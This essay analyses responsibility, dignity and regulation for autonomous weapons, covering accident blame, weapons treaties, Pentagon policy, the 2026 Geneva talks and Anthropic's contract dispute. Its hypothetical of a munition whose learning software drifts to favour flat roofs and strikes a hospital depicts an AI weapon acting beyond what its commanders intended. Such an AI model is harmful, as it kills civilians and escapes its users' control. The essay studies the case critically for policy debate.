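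Matthias had already rejected this kind of answer. In a note about his lifts, he said that a statistic about how well most of them work doesn't show who is responsible when one fails. But Simpson and Müller are answering a different question. An error rate may justify using a munition without establishing who should answer for the nurse's death.

Simpson and Müller argue that an autonomous weapon must expose civilians on the enemy's side to less risk than an all-human force would, and that the army must keep that risk as low as the technology allows. Reducing the total number of deaths isn't enough. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for most people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for a million of them, leaving 11. The second policy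 saves more lives, but those million people can object that it makes them five times more likely to die than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can avoid this objection, because enemy civilians could be safer than they would be with an all-human force.

As with Arkin's robots, nobody has shown this in practice, and an army with safer munitions may simply use more of them.

A state can also pay compensation when no individual is guilty. In the original case, the strike on the hospital might not be a violation, because the major took proper care. A government could still accept strict liability and pay for every such strike regardless of fault. The United States did something similar after one of its warships shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The Navy did not punish the captain, but in 1996 the government agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims,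 without admitting legal liability.

*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that someone in a prestigious office accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. A victim's family would then know who was responsible, though that person's only fault might be having signed the agreement. The proposal may do more good before a war, since anyone about to sign would have a strong reason to ask how well the weapon works.

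The philosopher Peter Königs thinks responsibility gaps exist but need not be a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity nobody minds. That argument is largely about words. Compensation and careful testing could make a gap much less serious without closing it.

### Whether the machine or the major does the killing

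A state that compensates every victim's family might still wrong the people it kills. Many people feel that being killed by a machine is especially degrading. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, tries to explain this feeling and finds that the strength of the objection depends on who does the killing.

He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that people must treat their enemies as persons even in war. A soldier who asks whether the person in his sights is a combatant recognises that this person may have a right not to be shot. If the munition killed the nurse without anyone choosing her as a target, nobody considered whether she had that right. Better accuracy would not answer this objection, because the wrong is that no person decided whether she should live.

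But the munition may be only the means by which the major kills. In that case, her attitude to the people she might hit is what matters. She doesn't know who they are, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away usually doesn't know either. If his attack can be compatible with respect, hers might be too. On this view, the objection has to rest on what people in a society conventionally regard as disrespectful.

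Sparrow thinks that a convention can still matter morally. Mutilating a dead enemy causes no pain, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. He takes public hostility to robots that kill as evidence of a similar convention. But conventions change, and if people grow used to autonomous weapons over twenty years, using them may no longer express contempt. Supporters of a ban could reply that governments should write the convention into law before that happens.

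Critics of autonomous weapons therefore cannot both make the strong version of the dignity objection and hold the major fully responsible. The strong version requires them to say that the machine does the killing, which gives her the excuse that Robillard fears. To hold her fully responsible, they have to treat the munition as her tool, which supports only the weaker version. Sparrow concedes that at least some autonomous weapons now in early development probably have no agency.

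### The comparison with self-driving cars

A self-driving car that kills a pedestrian raises similar questions. Nobody can punish the car, the manufacturer may not have foreseen the accident, and the owner wasn't driving. In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) complains that philosophers treat this gap in responsibility as a problem to solve for cars but as a reason to ban weapons. He finds the same double standard in worries about hacking, malfunctions and whether machines can recognise people. He thinks we should accept both technologies or reject both, unless someone can find a morally relevant difference.

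Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser had looked for such a difference. They compare an autonomous weapon to a soldier with no conscience, who obeys the laws of war but never sees the harm he does as a reason to hold back. They think life-and-death decisions must be made for the right reasons. A self-driving car can't act for moral reasons either, but its purpose is peaceful and it rarely has to make a lethal choice. Dombrovszki answers that killing combatants in a just war is permissible, so only mistaken killings should count in the comparison. He also thinks it may be enough for commanders to have the right intentions.

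Dombrovszki is right that the responsibility gap is not unique to weapons. Matthias's own examples include a Mars rover, cancer-diagnosis software and a robot dog. But a country can close the gap on its own roads. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, the person in the driving seat will not face prosecution for how the car drives while it is driving itself, and the company behind the system will answer to a regulator. Injured people can claim from an insurer.

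The nurse's family live in an enemy country and have no such help. American law, for example, bars claims against the government arising from its forces' combat activities in wartime. Dombrovszki assumes that autonomous weapons would operate only in militarised zones and so would probably not endanger civilians, but the hospital was in such a zone. A government can therefore consistently permit self-driving cars and reject autonomous weapons, at least until it offers foreign victims something like the protection it gives its own pedestrians.

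### The nearest person

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses this and other accidents to argue that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish thinks operators similarly absorb blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

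Her main example, like Perrow's, is Three Mile Island. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made a bad mistake by shutting off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water remained, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters. A presidential commission recognised these wider problems but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

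Elish describes only a few famous accidents, so she can't show how often blame falls this way. The operators in her cases were not always blameless. The Uber driver had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, although federal investigators also criticised the company's safety practices. MIT Technology Review, writing about Elish's work, distinguishes who deserves the blame from who gets it.

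An Army board recommended a reprimand for one officer after the Patriot shootdowns, which fits Elish's account. In the hospital case, investigators would go first to the major, whose name is on the order. The engineers who let the software keep learning and the officials who failed to monitor it are further away and harder to identify. Sparrow fears that armies will punish officers unfairly because nobody else can be held responsible. Elish's cases suggest that armies may do so even when other people deserve more of the blame.

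### Whether a rule about blame would save lives

The blame claim is right that no existing weapon is responsible for killing, but it doesn't follow that some person is always guilty. A parliament can still pass a law that makes an officer, a ministry or a manufacturer answerable for an unlawful killing. Whether such a law would prevent deaths depends largely on whether those it names can reduce the risk.

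Suppose, with invented figures, that an army plans to release 1,000 munitions, each with a 1 percent chance of hitting a hospital, for an expected ten strikes on hospitals. More careful checks of each area by officers would cut the chance to 0.8 percent, or eight strikes. If the ministry spent $10 million to give the munitions a map of hospitals to avoid, the chance would fall to 0.2 percent, or two strikes. A law that punishes only officers can prevent two strikes at most, because officers can't redesign the munition. A law that makes the ministry pay $2 million for each hospital hit gives it a reason to buy the map, since eight fewer strikes would save it $16 million. At $1 million per hospital, the map would save only $8 million, less than it costs.

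The enemy might respond to the map by putting more radars on hospitals. The threat of prison could also lead an officer to choose a cruder weapon that is less likely to get her into trouble, or to have a subordinate approve every target, although automation bias could make that approval a weak safeguard. There seems to be hardly any direct evidence on whether armies that punish or pay for mistaken strikes go on to make fewer of them. In Afghanistan, civilian deaths fell after commanders tightened the rules on air strikes, which they did without first convicting anyone.

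Any of these laws would also require someone to find out why the munition attacked. The army holds the records of what the software had learned, and the munition was destroyed. If the ministry pays only when its own investigators confirm a mistake, it has a financial reason not to look closely. A law could remove that reason by making the ministry pay unless it can prove that its munition did not hit the hospital.

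## What governments regulate: the use or the weapon

Laws about compensation and punishment apply after a weapon has killed someone. Governments can also decide in advance what armies may do with a weapon, or whether they may have it at all. The policy claim allows only rules about users and uses.

International humanitarian law regulates both how weapons are used and which weapons are allowed. Some of its rules apply whatever the weapon. Attackers must aim at military targets, take precautions to spare civilians, and call off an attack if they expect it to harm civilians excessively. A soldier who shoots a prisoner with a lawful rifle commits a war crime. States have also banned some weapons outright, including poison gas, and armies may not use any weapon that cannot be directed at a military target or that by its nature causes needless suffering.

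A rule about a weapon can also turn into a rule about its use. In the 1860s the Russian army developed a bullet to blow up ammunition wagons, which exploded when it hit something hard. A later version also exploded when it hit a person. Russia did not want to use it on people or to face enemies who did, so in 1868 it persuaded other states to renounce explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. In the First World War, airmen found that small explosive bullets were good for shooting down aircraft. The ICRC's study of customary law now describes the rule more narrowly, as a ban on shooting people with bullets that explode inside the body.

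### Blinding lasers and landmines

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It does not cover a rangefinder that blinds someone by accident. By 1995, a Chinese company had offered a blinding laser for sale and the United States had been developing lasers that could damage eyes, but no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since then.

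Armies gave up little by obeying the ban on blinding lasers. A bullet stops a soldier more reliably than a laser, and any army that blinded enemy soldiers could expect the enemy to do the same to its own. Armies might have bought few of these weapons even without a treaty, so the ban may not be the complete success it appears to be.

Armies had used anti-personnel mines by the million, and states first tried to regulate that use. Under CCW rules agreed in 1996, at least 90 percent of the mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Many governments thought this was too weak. Canada invited them to negotiate outside the CCW, where any country could block a ban, and 14 months later 122 states signed a treaty against making, keeping or using anti-personnel mines.

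Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and about 40 countries have stopped making them. Recorded casualties fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, then rose again because of new wars. The treaty doesn't explain the whole fall, because some wars ended in those years and donors paid for a lot of mine clearance. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine.

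Russia's invasion also led some members to leave the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. The treaty does not let a country leave during a war, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations. When the Baltic and Polish defence ministers recommended leaving, they said their countries would still protect civilians as humanitarian law requires. This is the policy claim that a careful army may have a weapon, applied to mines.

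Finland has a good case for withdrawing from the Mine Ban Treaty. It joined in 2012, destroyed about a million mines, and shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, which never gave up its own. Mines that Finnish soldiers lay in fenced fields and mark on maps should harm fewer civilians than mines that retreating fighters leave in Syrian villages. But fences fall down, maps get lost, and a front line can move past a minefield in a day. The withdrawals may also make it easier for less careful governments to justify their own mines. None of the five withdrawing countries is at war, so nobody can yet compare their promises with how they use mines in combat.

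Autonomous weapons are more like mines than blinding lasers in that armies want them. Radio jamming already gives both sides in Ukraine a reason to let drones find their own targets. Supporters of a treaty conclude that states should agree to one before armies come to depend on these weapons. Opponents can cite Finland to argue that countries will abandon such a treaty as soon as they feel threatened.

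### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets a rule that falls between banning a weapon and judging each attack. It requires each country that has joined the protocol to check whether the law would forbid a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons anyway. Each government runs its own reviews and rarely publishes them.

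A review works best when the weapon stays the same afterwards. The munition that learned to favour flat roofs might have passed review when the army bought it, because it learned this later. Reviewers would have to examine it again whenever its behaviour changed significantly, and someone would first have to notice the change.

Reviewers are also under pressure to work faster. Under a Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lawyers must generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and officials must treat delay as an operational risk. This urgency is reasonable when a base has no protection from drones, and lawyers may need little time to review a system much like one they have already approved. But ten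 days would be very short for reviewing a weapon whose target-recognition software nobody fully understands.

### What the Pentagon requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Defense Department said the update did not change this requirement. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews in an emergency, but not the legal review. The directive does not apply to mines.

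War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by a former official whose office rewrote the Pentagon's directive, explains that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon. It also deliberately does not require a person to approve each attack, although many people believe it does. For example, sailors can switch the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships, into a mode in which it fires without further approval. The human judgement comes earlier, when the commander decides to authorise the gun and the operator decides to switch modes. The Pentagon exempts such defensive systems from the extra reviews.

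The former official also imagines an air-to-air missile that uses AI to find an enemy aircraft after launch, when jamming has cut off communications and nobody can call it back. He argues that it would differ from existing radar-guided missiles only in having a smarter seeker, since a commander would still authorise the attack and a pilot would still launch it.

The comparison is fair if the pilot fires at a particular aircraft and the missile flies for a minute, but it is less convincing for a weapon that searches a region for two hours. The directive requires a weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or ask for instructions. But the commander chooses that time and area, and the word "appropriate" doesn't limit how many engagements may follow from one decision. Even this defender of the directive is cautious about attacks against people.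 He finds it easier to imagine proving that a weapon can recognise enemy ships or planes than proving that it can judge whether an individual is a combatant.

The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI, calls for clear ethical guidelines, and holds commanders responsible for what happens in their area.

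A Pentagon official, asked about the doctrine, told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This may accurately describe current practice, if the fixed rules of a gun like the Phalanx don't count as AI. But the directive doesn't require the Pentagon to keep to what the official said.

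In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The deadline passed in September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December. It also kept the April doctrine from the public, so it may have revised the directive without announcing it. Until a text appears, outsiders can't tell whether the policy still requires appropriate human judgement.

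The Pentagon has been much more open about its plans to buy and use these weapons. On 30 September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He argued that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had spread precise, low-cost weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have an initial version of the command working by 1 October. The president can create the command himself, but The National Law Review notes that the Senate must confirm its commander and that the budget powers Hegseth wants may require a new law.

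Despite its name, the command has an approved mission to build and sustain "unmanned capabilities", which include drones that a pilot steers the whole time. Its creation therefore shows that the Pentagon wants far more drones, but not how many will choose their own targets.

### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, such as those whose software is opaque to their users, and autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the targets, area, duration and number of attacks. It also wants these weapons kept away from places where civilians are present and supervised by a person who can switch them off.

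Under these rules, a warship could keep its automatic missile defence. An army could use a radar-hunting munition, but not over a 400-square-kilometre area that contains a hospital. The munition that changed its own preferences would be illegal if its users could no longer predict what it would attack. The anti-personnel mine would also break the rules, because it attacks whoever steps on it.

The United States, Russia and Israel reply that existing law is enough, as The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The ICRC agrees that existing law applies but thinks it leaves too much unclear. According to the peace group WILPF, the ICRC asked at a session of the expert talks for a text explaining how the rules apply to autonomous weapons and adding specific measures. For example, an officer must already take precautions before an attack,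 but no treaty specifies whether two hours is too long to let a weapon search.

The ban on attacking people is the harder part to defend. The hypothetical face-matching drone killed one person where a bomb would have killed ten. Under the proposal, an army could not use the drone but might lawfully use the bomb if the target was important enough. The ICRC could answer that few real drones would be this accurate, that a man can surrender after the drone takes off, and that a government with such a convenient weapon would probably use it more often. It also objects on moral grounds, however accurate the drone is. But if the drone is this accurate and the number of attacks stays the same, this part of the ban would lead to more deaths.

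### The Geneva conference

The CCW's expert group had spent years on possible rules. In early September 2026, the convention's 128 member states agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A diplomat could argue that the new rules don't apply to mines because a mine doesn't identify anything. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told Reuters that the United States and Russia had weakened the September text.

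In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, but they don't bind states as a treaty would.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama took a stronger proposal to the CCW conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. They wanted states to negotiate a new protocol and, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, to adopt it within a year. The chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. Britain, Germany and France suggested negotiating a text first and deciding later whether it would be binding.

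The United States proposed five more years of work on non-binding rules. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes a working paper of 4 November in which the United States argued that states could adopt and update such rules more quickly than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the countries that joined. The United States also said that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that appropriate use of autonomy had reduced risks to civilians. The record of ships' missile defences supports the claim about reduced risks, at least at sea, but that claim covers only appropriate use and doesn't address what happens when an army uses autonomy badly.

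Kommersant reports that Russia and Israel, like the United States, considered the demands for a protocol premature and excessive. Russia held up the first day by insisting that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported this, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but the meeting still had to adjourn.

One country can block a proposal because the CCW decides by consensus. If each of its 128 members had only a 1 percent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 percent. The chance was lower in Geneva because several members had already made their objections clear. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots reported 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but a single objection could still block the proposal.

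Early on 21 November the delegates agreed to have the experts develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the conference settled on "develop". The old mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), so allowing the experts to write the instrument itself is a modest advance. The United States avoided committing to binding rules, and its opponents got a deadline in two years instead of five.

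Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the path to a binding instrument is "still open". The members would have to agree on it by consensus. The article mentions the General Assembly as another place to start negotiations. Supporters could then adopt a treaty without the largest military powers, as happened with mines.

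### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also try to limit how armies use what they make. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, won a Pentagon contract in 2025 worth up to $200 million. Its terms ruled out using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

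Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's AI is unreliable, not on principle. He wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. According to the Bloomberg report, the company also insisted that people should make the final decision to use force.

The Pentagon answered that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a private company should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. Officers can't plan an operation around software whose maker might object halfway through. Amodei is unelected, and elected politicians and the courts already oversee the armed forces.

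In February, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in a separate case in April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label. Neither interim ruling settled how far a supplier may limit the military's use of its products. In June, Bloomberg still described Anthropic as providing its tools to the Pentagon's classified networks.

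The dispute is hard to place in the argument about whether to regulate weapons or their uses. Anthropic sold the Pentagon a general tool and tried to forbid particular uses of it. Someone who accepts the policy claim could support that approach. The two sides disagreed about who should write the rules. A gunmaker who says that only the shooter matters gives up any say over how the gun is used after the sale. Anthropic tried to keep some control over how its tool was used, while the Pentagon, as the user, claimed sole control.

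A supplier's veto is also weak if the customer can go elsewhere. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon as the dispute came to a head. Its published terms forbid using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. But Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite it, so that clause alone may forbid very little. OpenAI said, as a further safeguard, that its models would run only in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves. A weapon that has to work through jamming could not depend on a model in a data centre, though one with a good connection might.

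### What each position assumes about risk

These positions depend on different predictions about what armed forces will do.

| Position | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| United States: non-binding rules | Autonomy used well spares civilians, and most armies will use it well without a treaty |
| ICRC: two bans, limits on the rest | Users cannot foresee enough when targets are people or the software is opaque, and a ban would restrain careless armies too |
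| Seven states: a protocol soon | The ICRC is right about the risks, and armies will be harder to restrain once they rely on these weapons |
| Countries leaving the mine treaty | Invasion is a greater danger to their people than mines that their own soldiers lay |
| Anthropic: limits set by the maker | Today's models make too many mistakes, and the customer's own rules may not prevent their use |
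| Pentagon: any lawful use | Law and the chain of command prevent misuse, and a supplier's refusal could endanger troops |

A weapon that helps careful armies spare civilians can still raise total civilian deaths if careless armies have it too. Suppose 100 armies could have such a weapon. Fifty are careful, and each would kill ten fewer civilians a year with it than with a cruder weapon. The other 50 are careless, and each would kill 40 more. If all 100 have the weapon, civilian deaths rise by 50 × 40 − 50 × 10 = 1,500 a year. A ban that every army obeyed would prevent this increase.

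If the careful armies are the only ones that obey the ban, it prevents none of the harm and loses the 500 lives they would have saved. This is the best argument for the American position, and for Finland's. If all the careful armies obey, the ban saves more lives than it loses only if it also stops at least 13 of the 50 careless ones, which would save 13 × 40 = 520 lives.

Rules of use have an advantage here, because an army that starts to follow them keeps the weapon and uses it well. Each careless army that becomes careful saves 50 lives a year, because it stops taking 40 and starts sparing ten. Reforming ten armies would therefore save 500 lives a year. A ban would have to stop more than 25 careless armies to do better, since stopping exactly 25 would save the same number (25 × 40 − 500 = 500).

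The policy claim that governments should regulate a weapon's use rather than ban it is right for a given weapon if rules of use would reform nearly as many armies as a ban would stop. Rules on anti-personnel mines probably would not, because they are harder to enforce than a ban. A new mine found in a country that has banned them shows that somebody broke the rule, whereas proving that a soldier laid a permitted mine carelessly requires finding out what he knew at the time. A ban also closes factories, which makes mines harder for careless armies to buy.

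A ban on autonomous weapons would lose some of these advantages, because a drone that needs its pilot's approval to attack can look the same as one that doesn't, and the same factory can build both. A ban might still work better for weapons that target people than for those that target radars. Careful armies have less to lose by giving up weapons that target people, at least while software can't reliably tell fighters from civilians. If software becomes able to do that, more people would die because careful armies gave up these weapons, so a ban would have to stop a larger number of careless armies to be worthwhile.
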